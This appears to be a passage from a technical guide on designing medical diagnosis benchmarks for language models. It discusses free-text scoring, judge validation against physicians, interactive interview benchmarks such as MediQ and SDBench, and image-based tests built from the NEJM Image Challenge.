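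Earlier work proposed that models choose the least incorrect option, a sensible strategy on ordinary exams, where one option is always right. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), most models scored no more than 48.5% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer. People may have similar trouble, since *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports parallel patterns in humans and models. That study also replaced a wrong option with "None of the above", a control that the MedQA experiment lacks. If accuracy falls even when the right answer is still listed, the new option itself is lowering accuracy.

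The effect extends beyond models from early 2025. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that nearly every model scored substantially lower on questions with no correct option. Such questions test a useful ability, since doctors need to notice when no disease on their list fits. But a low score on them is weak evidence that a model's original answers came from pattern matching.

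### Scoring a free-text diagnosis

The cheapest method is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if its text matches the key after minor clean-up. It is far too strict for free-text diagnosis. On the 200 MedQA diagnosis questions that Miao and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 scored 12% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20%, although strong models answer more than 90% of MedQA questions correctly when given answer options.

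Exact match also favours models that have learned the benchmark's vocabulary. Miao and colleagues trained a small model on a dataset with standard disease labels, and it matched 60.8% of the labels in that dataset's test set, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.2. The small model may be better at diagnosis, but some of its advantage must come from knowing which names the benchmark uses. Exact match is safe only if the model has to pick from a fixed list of names or codes, which then acts as a very long set of answer options.

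A second choice is how many diagnoses to allow. Top-1 accuracy counts a case as correct only if the first diagnosis is right, while top-10 accuracy counts it as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of ten. A longer list suits the early stage of a consultation, when a doctor mainly wants to avoid overlooking something, but it also rewards broad guessing.

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the opening of each of 50 recent CPCs. With about 40 of a typical case's 1,080 words, the model included the right diagnosis in its top ten for 42% of cases but ranked it first in only 12%. In one case, it correctly ranked a rare inflammation of the brain first after seeing only "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". The case appeared after the model's training cutoff, so the most likely explanation is that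 the model had learned which diseases journals tend to publish about young women. A builder who uses ranked lists should also report top-1 accuracy.

Both measures still require deciding whether two names mean the same disease. A judge model can do this with a rubric, a written set of scoring rules. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had doctors write a five-point rubric for SDBench, the benchmark in which models order their own tests. The judge uses it to compare the answer with the key on the disease, its cause, its site, how specific the answer is and whether it is complete. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's care would stay largely the same.

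Suppose the key is "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*", a bacterial infection of the heart's lining or valves. The rubric would probably score these answers as follows:

| Answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *S. aureus* endocarditis with an abscess beside the valve, which the case confirms | 5 | More specific than the key, and the added detail is right |
| Bacterial endocarditis | 4 | Right disease, but the species is missing |
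| Endocarditis caused by a fungus | 3 | Right kind of disease, but the wrong cause would change the treatment |
| Heart failure | 2 | A possible result of the disease, without its cause |
| Kidney stones | 1 | Wrong organ |

The headline score depends on where the line between scores of 3 and 4 is drawn, and doctors could reasonably draw it elsewhere. Nori and colleagues give "bacterial endocarditis" as an example of a broader answer that can lead to the same treatment, but an infection specialist might object that the best antibiotic depends on the species of bacteria.

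The judge also needs a way to grade answers that are narrower than the key. If the key is "bacterial endocarditis" and the model answers "*S. aureus* endocarditis", the extra detail is an improvement if *S. aureus* grew in the patient's blood culture and an error if another bacterium did. The key alone doesn't show which bacterium grew, so Nori and colleagues gave their judge the whole case file.

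### Validating a judge against physicians

A capable model with a good rubric can still be a poor judge. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to free-text answers in seven studies, and had several models score the same answers. On CPC diagnoses, physicians gave an average of 88% of the maximum score, GPT-5 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% and Claude Opus 4.6 71%. A team could therefore change its reported score by nine percentage points by switching from one of these models to another.

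Builders can't fix this by adding a constant to a judge's scores either, because Claude was the harshest of the three judges on the CPCs but the most lenient on emergency cases, where it gave higher scores than the physicians did. Builders therefore have to validate a judge on the same kind of cases it will score.

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues recommend starting with 50 to 100 answers from a handful of cases. The answers should come from weak and strong models, and from people where relevant, because a sample of mostly good answers is a poor test of whether the judge can recognise bad ones. At least two physicians score each answer. Their agreement with each other sets the standard for the judge, which can hardly be expected to agree with them more often than they agree among themselves. On the CPCs, physicians were within one point of each other 92% of the time. But if only the top score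 counts as correct, physicians one point apart can still disagree about whether an answer is correct, so a builder should also compare the final right-or-wrong verdicts.

A lenient judge can still have high overall agreement with physicians. If physicians accept 90 of 100 answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore reports agreement separately for the items physicians accepted and those they rejected. A judge that accepts everything would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

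It also matters whether a judge errs by being too strict or too lenient. In-house physicians checked 112 verdicts for Nori and colleagues and disagreed with five, four of them because the judge had been too strict. The judge in *ROUNDS* erred by being too lenient. For CPC-Bench, Buckley, Conci and colleagues compared their judge with physicians on 1,467 lists of diagnoses and found 86% agreement.

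If physicians review a random sample of acceptances and another of rejections, a builder can correct the score. Let *A* be the share of answers the judge accepts, *v* the share of those that physicians confirm, and *w* the share of rejected answers that physicians would have accepted. The corrected accuracy is

*T* = *Av* + (1 − *A*)*w*.

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of answers. If physicians confirm 90% of the accepted answers and would have accepted 10% of the rejected ones, the corrected accuracy is 58%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, although one verdict in ten is wrong. They may not cancel for every model, so the sample should be large enough to check each model separately, or at least the top-ranked ones.

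When agreement is too low, giving the judge a few scored examples may not help. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues found that this raised agreement on some tasks and lowered it on others. Fine-tuning worked more reliably. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a small set of physician-scored cases raised its agreement on the CPCs from 82% to 92%, level with the physicians.

### When to use each format

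Free text is the better choice for measuring how well a model diagnoses, because physicians aren't given four options when they see a patient. It suits questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis and have one well-established answer. It also leaves more room for strong models' scores to differ, since their multiple-choice scores on MedQA are now close to the limit set by faulty questions. The main expense is the physicians' time to validate the judge. Running it costs little: Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $105 for more than 60,000 verdicts, including those for a separate test of whether models could reconstruct questions from their options.

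Answer options are better if no physicians are available for that work, or if the aim is to compare a model with exam candidates or with older published scores. They also suit questions about treatment or the next test, where several answers may be defensible and the list shows which ones the question writer wanted to compare. They can also test a specific distinction, such as chlamydia against gonorrhoea, if the builder picks wrong options that doctors actually confuse with the right one.

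A builder starting from MedQA can use both formats with little extra work. After removing the questions that depend on their options, the builder can run the remaining diagnosis questions in both formats, with the same instructions and the same allowance for reasoning. The free-text result should be the main score, and the multiple-choice result can help explain the errors. If a model picks the right disease from the list but can't name it without the list, it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve it. If it gets both wrong, it is worth checking the answer key before attributing the error to the model.

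## Turning exam questions into patient interviews, as MediQ does

Removing the answer options doesn't remove any findings from the vignette, so the benchmark still tests how well a model interprets findings but not how well it collects them. A doctor who doesn't ask a patient with a fever about recent travel may never consider malaria.

An interactive benchmark holds back most of the vignette and makes the model ask for it. MediQ does this with existing exam questions, so it is cheap to build. SDBench uses NEJM teaching cases and puts a price on every diagnostic test. Both must handle questions that the written case doesn't answer, since the model can ask about anything.

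### From a vignette to an interview

Li and colleagues converted two sets of cases. The first, iMedQA, is an interactive version of MedQA, and they used its 1,272 development questions to develop their system. The second, iCRAFT-MD, has 140 dermatology cases from CRAFT-MD, an earlier test of how language models handle medical conversations. Of these, 100 come from an online question bank, and clinicians wrote the other 40.

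The model being tested starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with the question and the answer options. A language model breaks the rest of the vignette into single facts, which a simulated patient reveals when asked. For example, the vignette about a 40-year-old woman who can't sleep becomes ten facts, including that she wakes early, has lost 4 kg and takes no medicines.

Li and colleagues' conference slides use another case to show how an interview could go. A 27-year-old woman, pregnant for the first time, comes for a prenatal visit at nine weeks. The question is what most likely caused her anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The options are vitamin B12 deficiency, gestational anaemia, iron deficiency and thalassaemia trait, an inherited and usually harmless fault in making haemoglobin.

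Suppose the model's first question is about her diet, and the answer is that she is vegetarian. That makes a shortage of iron or B12 more likely. Iron deficiency is also the most common cause of anaemia in pregnancy, so a model that stopped asking questions here would probably choose it.

Suppose it then asks about the size of her red blood cells. The record gives an average volume of 65 cubic micrometres, well below the usual 80 to 100. B12 deficiency tends to make the cells larger, and the normal thinning of the blood in pregnancy doesn't change their size, so the remaining candidates are iron deficiency and thalassaemia trait.

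For its third question, the model asks how many red cells she has. The count is 5.5 million per cubic millimetre, which is high for a woman, especially one with anaemia. Iron deficiency usually lowers the count, while people with thalassaemia trait often have many small cells. The model should now choose thalassaemia trait. The patient also emigrated from Nepal, and thalassaemia is fairly common in South Asia, but the model didn't ask where she was from.

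Even this successful interview is odd in some ways. Few patients know the volume of their red cells, so the simulated patient is also supplying laboratory results. The opening facts don't mention anaemia, which appears only in the query. If the model had asked about heavy periods or ferritin, the standard blood test for iron stores, it would have received no information, because the question writer included neither.

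### The simulated patient

A second language model plays the patient. Li and colleagues compared three designs, all using GPT-3.5:

| Design | How it replies | Factuality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Reads the record and answers, with no further instructions | 55.9 | 75.5 |
| Instruct | Same, but with instructions to use only the record and to decline if it has no answer | 62.8 | 78.6 |
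| Fact-Select | Reads the record as a list of single facts and repeats at most two that answer the question | 89.1 | 79.9 |

Factuality is the percentage of statements in the patient's replies that the record supports. To measure relevance, the team turned each fact in a record into a question and scored how similar in meaning the patient's reply was to that fact.

The Direct patient sometimes replied with only "Yes" when the doctor needed details. In one case it reported starting insulin the week before, although according to the record the patient took no medicines. Such inventions are a serious fault in a benchmark because a model could reason correctly from the false fact, reach the wrong diagnosis and lose the mark for the simulated patient's mistake.

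The team's measure of factuality probably exaggerates Fact-Select's lead. Their program counted a statement as supported if it was close enough in meaning to a fact in the record. This favours a design that copies the facts and penalises a bare "Yes" even when it is true. The team also had annotators compare pairs of replies to 500 questions. Fact-Select won 64% of its comparisons, against 36% for Direct and 37% for Instruct, but the team had told the annotators to mark down yes-or-no replies. Fact-Select still looks like the best of the three, and the team used it in all later experiments.

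The replies from MediQ's simulated patient read like lines from a medical chart, such as "Patient is not on any medications." Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and bring up unrelated problems. MediQ therefore tests whether a model knows what to ask, but gives little evidence of whether the model could get the answer from a real person.

### The model as the doctor

On the doctor's side, the interview has five steps:

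1. **Assess.** The model writes a paragraph about the patient, the options and any missing information. It does this only once.
2. **Decide whether to answer.** The model judges whether it knows enough to choose an option.
3. **Ask.** If it doesn't, it asks one specific question.
4. **Add the reply.** The system adds the question and the patient's reply to the conversation log, and returns to step 2.
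5. **Answer.** Once the model is confident enough, it chooses an option.

In the Basic version, the model is instructed to answer with a letter if confident and otherwise ask a question. In other versions, the model first states its confidence as yes or no, as a number from 0 to 1, or on a five-point scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident". With the number or the scale, the system keeps asking questions until the rating reaches a set threshold. The best version used the five-point scale, asked the model for a one-sentence reason, and averaged three ratings.

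The answer options stay visible throughout, so a model tested on MediQ can use them to choose its questions. In the anaemia case, anyone who knows how the four conditions affect red cells can see from the options that cell size is worth asking about.

### Results from 2024

Li and colleagues tested four models under five conditions. "Initial" means that the model had only the age, sex and main complaint and couldn't ask anything. The last column is calculated from the others:

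| Cases and model | Full vignette | Initial | No patient information | Basic interview | Best interview | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMedQA, Llama-3-8B | 68.1% | 52.0% | 40.4% | 33.0% | 45.8% | Below zero |
| iMedQA, Llama-3-70B | 84.7% | 58.5% | 46.3% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 9% |
| iMedQA, GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 45.6% | 36.7% | 42.2% | 50.2% | 45% |
| iMedQA, GPT-4 | 79.7% | 54.5% | 42.2% | 55.4% | 66.1% | 46% |
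| iCRAFT-MD, Llama-3-8B | 76.4% | 51.4% | 29.3% | 42.9% | 50.0% | Below zero |
| iCRAFT-MD, Llama-3-70B | 82.1% | 60.7% | 52.9% | 62.1% | 72.1% | 53% |
| iCRAFT-MD, GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 53.6% | 29.3% | 45.0% | 59.3% | 20% |
| iCRAFT-MD, GPT-4 | 91.4% | 67.9% | 43.6% | 73.6% | 84.3% | 70% |

The most widely quoted result is that models did worse when they were free to ask questions. Li and colleagues report an average relative fall of 11.3% from the Initial condition to the Basic interview. The table gives a similar figure for iMedQA, about 12%, but about 9% over all eight rows. Much of the fall comes from Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, which dropped from 52.0% to 33.0% on iMedQA, below its score with no patient information. Without Llama-3-8B, the average fall on iMedQA is about 4%, and GPT-4 did slightly better with questions, so the result mainly applies to the weaker models of 2024.

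In most cases the models asked nothing. When they did ask, they often requested information that wasn't in the record, then repeated the question after the patient failed to answer. For GPT-3.5, deleting either the unanswerable or the repeated questions raised accuracy by about 2 points. Deleting the repeats and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised it by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the Initial condition. The interviews had collected useful facts, but the model used them poorly in a long dialogue.

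Bad questions can't explain all of Llama-3-8B's 19-point drop in accuracy. Even if the model asked questions in half of the iMedQA cases, its accuracy on those cases would have had to fall by 38 points, to around 14%, which is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The change of instructions probably lowered accuracy even when the model asked nothing.

Better decisions about when to answer helped every model. Li and colleagues report that the best version beat the Basic interview by 22.3% in relative terms. They also calculate how much of the lost information the interview made up for. If *S* is accuracy with the initial facts, *F* accuracy with the full vignette and *I* accuracy after the interview, the share of the gap closed is

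(*I* − *S*)/(*F* − *S*).

MediQ reports this share as 51.2%, but its results table gives 45% for GPT-3.5 on iMedQA, the combination used for most of its analysis. The share varies widely between models. Llama-3-70B was the best of the four models at answering iMedQA questions from a full vignette, but it recovered only 9% of the accuracy it lost when it had to collect the facts itself. GPT-4 recovered 46% and beat Llama-3-70B in the interview, despite scoring 5 points lower on the full vignette.

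The iMedQA figures for the best version are probably a little too high, because the team tried many confidence thresholds on iMedQA and reported the best result for each method. The dermatology cases are a fairer test, since the team didn't use them to develop the system. The gains over the Basic interview were similar on those cases, from about 15% to 32%, but with only 140 cases, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points.

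Results for single specialties are much less certain. Li and colleagues highlight ophthalmology, where interaction raised accuracy from 18.2% to 45.5%. Those percentages match two and five correct answers out of eleven, so the improvement may amount to three questions.

### Training models to ask better questions

A MediQ score depends on how well a model asks questions, decides when to stop and interprets the answers. Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the first of these skills separately in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*. They trained models to ask better questions and used them only for the question step in MediQ. The patient and the final-answer step stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the questions.

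Their method, ALFA, defines a good question as one that is clear, focused, answerable by the patient, medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis and free of wording that suggests an answer. The team collected about 24,000 follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people describe their health problems. For a sample of these, a language model wrote a better and a worse version for each quality, such as a clearer and a vaguer one. A judge model removed pairs that didn't show the intended difference. The team then trained small Llama models to prefer the better version in each of the remaining 80,000 pairs.

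For the test, OpenAI's o1 model turned other forum conversations into 302 multiple-choice questions, which two medical experts checked:

| Model that asked the questions | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Trained to imitate the forum's questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| Trained on pairs labelled only "better" or "worse" | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| ALFA | 87.8% | 88.1% |

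With the larger model, ALFA raised accuracy by nearly 16 points, removing 56.6% of the errors. This is good evidence that the choice of questions matters and that even small models can learn to choose better ones. The evidence that defining six separate qualities helps is weaker. The larger ALFA model beat the one trained on simple "better" and "worse" labels by only 2.3 points, or seven test questions, and medical experts who compared questions from the smaller versions of these two models rated them equally good.

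The training and test questions also came from the same forum, which probably helped the trained models. The two experts agreed on 88.6% of the items, close to the top score, so some of the remaining "errors" may come from doubtful answer keys. The test shows that ALFA works for health questions that people post online, which differ from the diagnostic problems in a clinic.

Scores on MediQ have also risen since 2024. The model that Kriz and colleagues trained in 2026 got about 90% of MediQ's non-dermatology diagnosis cases right, whereas GPT-4's best interview score on iMedQA was 66.1%. The two studies used different selections of cases, so the difference doesn't measure progress exactly, but the poor interviewing results from 2024 don't show what current models can do.

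Other teams have built interviews from cases prepared for that purpose. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) presents VivaBench, a set of 1,762 physician-curated vignettes structured as interactive cases. This approach takes more work than converting an exam, but it lets the builders include facts that a doctor would probably ask about.

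### What the conversion can't fix

Li and colleagues chose MedQA and CRAFT-MD because they knew of no other datasets with enough patient detail to support a diagnosis. Most medical question sets test knowledge and have no patient to interview. The choice was reasonable, but the interviews still have the weaknesses of the original questions.

The main limitation is that most iMedQA queries don't ask for a diagnosis; the filter used by Kriz and colleagues found only 129 that do so directly. In the MediQ paper's main example, a woman can't sleep, and the query asks whether diazepam, paroxetine, zolpidem or trazodone is the best treatment. A model could interview her well, correctly conclude that she is depressed, and still lose the mark by choosing the wrong drug. The dermatology cases are a better test of diagnosis, but 140 skin patients can't represent medicine as a whole.

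The query and options also reveal a good deal before the interview begins. With no patient information, Llama-3-70B scored 46.3% on iMedQA. After correction for guessing, this means that it could work out about 28% of the questions.

Part of the explanation is that some answers are more common than others. Li and colleagues had a model name the most common of the four options without considering the patient, and that option was correct 33.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% with no information, so this strategy could account for most of its lead over random guessing. But its choice matched the most common option only half the time, which suggests that it also used other clues. The query may mention a finding, as in the anaemia case, and when the options are four drugs for sleep and depression, the patient's problem is fairly obvious. The model could also have memorised some of the vignettes,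 in which case it would have the patient's details before asking anything.

A builder can remove much of this help by hiding the options and replacing the query with a neutral request for the diagnosis. This requires a judge for free-text answers and works only for cases whose answer is a disease. The no-information condition is worth running either way, because it takes little effort and shows how much of the score doesn't depend on the interview.

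The lack of facts is harder to fix. An exam writer includes the ten or so details that the question needs, while a doctor could reasonably ask about dozens of others. When the model asks about one of those, the patient in MediQ replies that it can't answer and tells the model not to ask again. The model loses a turn, even though the question might have been excellent in a clinic. The refusal also suggests to the model that the exam question doesn't depend on that line of inquiry.

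### SDBench and its invented test results

Nori and colleagues had the same problem with SDBench, even though a CPC runs to several pages. They converted 304 consecutive NEJM cases, published from 2017 to 2025, into interviews. Each interview opens with two or three sentences about the patient. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. The model can then ask questions, order tests by name or give a diagnosis. It has no answer options and only one attempt at the diagnosis.

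A language model called the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) has the whole case file and releases findings on request. It refuses vague orders and doesn't interpret results. In early trials, it replied "Not Available" when the file had no answer. Nori and colleagues noticed that this reply showed the model being tested which requests departed from the workup in the published case, and discouraged other reasonable approaches. They therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without revealing that it is invented.

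In one published transcript, the patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swollen legs. The gatekeeper made up answers to nine of the model's 15 questions about her history. It also invented a normal blood test result, which made the model's first suspected diagnosis less likely. The model then suspected Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays. The gatekeeper invented results typical of that disease for both tests.

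Because the gatekeeper is given the final diagnosis, the results it invents may support the right answer more clearly than real tests would. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and a real X-ray can be normal in someone who is ill. Physicians reviewed 508 gatekeeper replies, covering both real and invented results, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate but found none that gave away the diagnosis. This is reassuring about individual replies, but it doesn't show that invented results are as ambiguous as real ones. Since the system records which results it invented, a builder could report accuracy separately for cases in which the decisive findings were real.

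When models can order any test, it still seems better for the gatekeeper to invent results than to refuse to answer. Inventing facts would be riskier for a converted exam question, because the vignette has so few that the gatekeeper would have to make up most of the patient's history. It could easily add a detail that makes a second answer defensible.

### Putting a price on tests

Without some penalty, the best strategy in such an interview is to order every test. SDBench therefore adds up the cost of reaching each diagnosis. A round of questions counts as one doctor's visit, at $300, and ends when the model orders a test. A language model matches each test to a standard American billing code, and the price comes from a large US health system's 2023 list. Fewer than 2% of tests have no match, and a language model estimates their prices.

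Nori and colleagues compared doctors, ordinary models and their own system, MAI-DxO. This system has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests:

| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors | 56 most recent | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | All 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
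| o3 | All 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | All 304 | 79.9% | About $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | All 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |

MAI-DxO with a budget was hardly more accurate than plain o3, but it spent less than a third as much. One case shows how it can save money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked the patient whether he had swallowed any sanitizer, confirmed with a blood test that he had, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

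The doctors' 19.9% is a poor estimate of how doctors perform in practice. They were all generalists working on cases the journal had picked for their difficulty, and they couldn't use search engines, books or colleagues. The prices are only a rough guide to good care, because they leave out pain, delay and the risk of a procedure. Every patient in SDBench has a disease worth publishing, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a serious illness.

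### The 56 most recent cases

Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, hidden from the developers until they had settled on their methods. The developers therefore could not adjust their instructions to suit these cases. Most of the cases also appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

Without a budget, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 47 of the 56 new cases (83.9%), slightly above its 81.9% on the full set. If it had relied heavily on remembering published cases, it should have done worse on the new ones, so the result is evidence against a large effect of memorization, though it can't rule out a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%, and the new cases may have been easier. Some of them also came out before the training cutoffs, and Nori and colleagues don't give a separate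 score for the later ones.

The protection also weakens with time. All 56 cases had appeared by mid-2025, so a model with a later training cutoff could have seen them all.

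## Building a test from image cases, as with the NEJM Image Challenge

In the benchmarks described so far, someone has already put most of what a doctor would see into words. In a test built on images, the model has to interpret the images itself. A common source of cases is the NEJM Image Challenge, a large public quiz with readers' votes on every case. However, the text and answer options often reveal the answer. In 2025, GPT-5 got two-thirds of the questions right with the image removed.

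### One quiz, several totals

The journal posts one case a week, sometimes with only the text "What is the diagnosis?", and publishes the answer and an explanation on the same website. Researchers report totals from 932 to 1,021 cases, partly because they collected the cases at different times. Buckley, Diao and colleagues found 948 up to 28 December 2023, and Buckley, Conci and colleagues found 1,021 up to 22 May 2025. The 73 additional cases match the 73 weeks between those dates.

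Exclusions explain other differences in the number of cases. Buckley, Diao and colleagues dropped three cases that GPT-4V refused to answer, which left 945. Saab and colleagues collected 942 and tested Med-Gemini on 934 of them. *OctoMed* (Ossowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 947 cases, following earlier researchers who had scraped the website. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, also started from 947, but content filters blocked the more graphic cases and left 743.

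Leaving out three cases hardly changes a score, but leaving out a fifth of the test could, since graphic images are unlikely to show a random sample of diseases. Dropping the cases that one model refuses also favours that model, so it is better to count refusals as wrong and report how many there were.

The choice of years has a larger effect on scores. Versions of GPT-4V scored 63% on all 945 cases, 81.6% on 207 recent ones, and 88.7% on the 348 most recent ones in a study that Buckley, Diao and colleagues cite. They attribute the higher scores to the longer text that comes with newer cases. GPT-4V Turbo scored 54% on cases from before 2018 and 79% on cases from January 2018 to April 2023, while readers scored about 50% in both periods.

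Differences in the amount of text between cases also weaken a check for memorization. GPT-4V Turbo's score of 89% on the 35 cases published after its training cutoff suggests that it didn't depend on memorized answers, but those cases may have been easier for it because they had more text.

### Which images the journal prints, and who can share them

The studies that use the quiz don't explain how the journal's editors choose images, so a benchmark builder has to infer their criteria from the published images. In earlier research, a dermatologist sorted 764 of the images and found that 311 (41%) showed skin disease, 219 were X-rays or other scans, 62 showed the mouth and 43 showed the eye. Buckley, Diao and colleagues describe the cases as often interesting, unusual or challenging. Diseases that don't show up in photographs or scans, such as migraine, can hardly appear.

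Copyright limits what a benchmark builder can share. Buckley, Conci and colleagues keep the full set on the same private leaderboard as their CPCs and plan to release only 30 Image Challenge questions. Teams that scrape the website get slightly different sets, which makes their scores harder to compare. A builder without permission to share the images could still publish the date of each case, along with any labels and exclusions, so that others can rebuild the same test from the journal's website.

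Keeping a copy private doesn't keep the cases secret, since the journal has already published the questions with their answers.

### Readers' votes as a human baseline

The median question has about 90,000 votes, so the average of 49% correct is very precise. But the votes don't show who the readers were, or whether they looked anything up or guessed. Beating this average is therefore weak evidence that a model is better than a doctor.

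Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, made a better baseline for 207 questions from 2020 to 2024. They recruited nine physicians, who each answered the questions in their own specialty:

| Who answered | Accuracy on 207 questions |
|---|---|
| Senior medical student, without references | 61.4% |
| Physicians, without references | 77.8% |
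| GPT-4V, without web access | 81.6% |
| Physicians, with references and internet searches | 95.2% |

On two-thirds of these questions, no more than 56% of readers had chosen the right answer, so the website's readers as a group probably did worse than the student. The physicians' scores are also uncertain, because only one physician answered the questions in each specialty. When a second physician answered the 34 internal medicine questions, the two agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The closed-book result may also overstate how well GPT-4V compares with doctors in practice, because it matched them only when they couldn't look anything up, as they normally can.

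Readers' votes are more useful for grading questions by difficulty. Jin, Chen and colleagues used them to divide the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds. The votes for each option also show which wrong answers are tempting, and can help identify answer keys that need checking.

### When the words are enough

One case from 2011 shows a rash and mentions that it was examined under ultraviolet light. Only 28% of readers chose the right answer, erythrasma, a bacterial skin infection, while 39% chose a fungal infection. GPT-4V got it right without the image, reasoning that erythrasma is the condition on the list that doctors identify with ultraviolet light, because it glows coral red. That medical knowledge is sound, but the question was meant to test whether the reader could recognise the rash.

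Buckley, Diao and colleagues measured how common this was in early image models. GPT-4V Turbo scored 63% with the image and the text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the image alone. The text ranged from 4 to 128 words, and the model did better on longer texts, but readers did not. On the longest questions, adding the image made no difference to the model's score.

The team also tested misleading text by taking 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had solved from the image alone and adding a note in which a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's suggestion 68% of the time. Part of this fall comes from how the team chose the cases. The model scored 37% with five options, so it probably guessed perhaps 150 of the 348 right answers and would have missed some of them on a second try even without the note. But guessing can't explain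 why it chose the colleague's suggestion so often.

Jin, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. The physicians marked each part. Of its correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was wrong or incomplete in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed a severe form of syphilis, but didn't recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles came from the same disease.

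These percentages depend on who marked the descriptions. Two physicians agreed only moderately on which image descriptions were flawed, and physicians who had answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so the true share of flawed descriptions could be higher. A flawed description doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, since a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

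### The Microsoft stress tests

Gu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025. These models are no longer current, but a builder can run the same tests on any model.

In the first test, they removed the images from the 743 cases that had passed the content filters. In the second, they used 175 cases that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Most of the text in these cases was as bare as "What is the diagnosis?", so a model without the image should score about 20%, the chance level for five options:

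| Model | 743 cases, with image | 743 cases, without | 175 cases, with image | 175 cases, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 66.28% | 37.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 67.42% | 37.14% |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 61.71% | 37.71% |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 58.86% | 33.71% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 46.29% | 3.43% |

The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly even with the images.

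GPT-5's score fell only 13 points without the images, so its 80.89% is a poor measure of how well it reads them. Its 66.28% on the 175 cases is a better measure, but even there it got 66 cases right without the image. Random guessing would have given about 35, and chance alone can't explain a gap that large.

GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy, 3.43%, because it usually replied that it couldn't see an image when asked to choose a diagnosis without one. That is the right response, but it counts as a failure when accuracy is measured. Refusals probably also explain much of GPT-4o's 30-point fall on the 743 cases, so the size of a fall doesn't show how much a model relies on images unless refusals are counted separately.

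The source of the cases also affects how well a test measures image reading. On 1,141 cases from a similar quiz in *JAMA*, another medical journal, GPT-5 scored 86.59% with images and 82.91% without. Most of those cases can be answered from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read images.

#### Reordering the options

Gu and colleagues next shuffled the answer options in the 175 cases. When the models answered without the image, shuffling lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points to 32.00%, o3's by 6.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.0, but didn't change o4-mini's. They take this as a sign that models rely partly on where the answer appears in the list.

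The evidence for that is weak, because GPT-5's score fell by only ten cases and the fall could be random. With the image, shuffling raised its score by eight cases, from 66.28% to 70.85%, and the team suggests that this rise may have been random variation. Repeating the test with several different orders would settle the question with little extra work.

#### Replacing the distractors

The clearest result came from replacing distractors with options taken from other cases in the quiz. GPT-5's accuracy moved in opposite directions depending on whether it had the image:

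| Distractors replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Replacing the distractors with diseases from unrelated cases makes the task easier when the image is shown, because those diseases rarely fit the picture. Without the image, GPT-5 did no better than chance once all the original distractors had been replaced, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini also fell to between 17% and 20%. The models' earlier success without the image therefore depended on the other options in the list.

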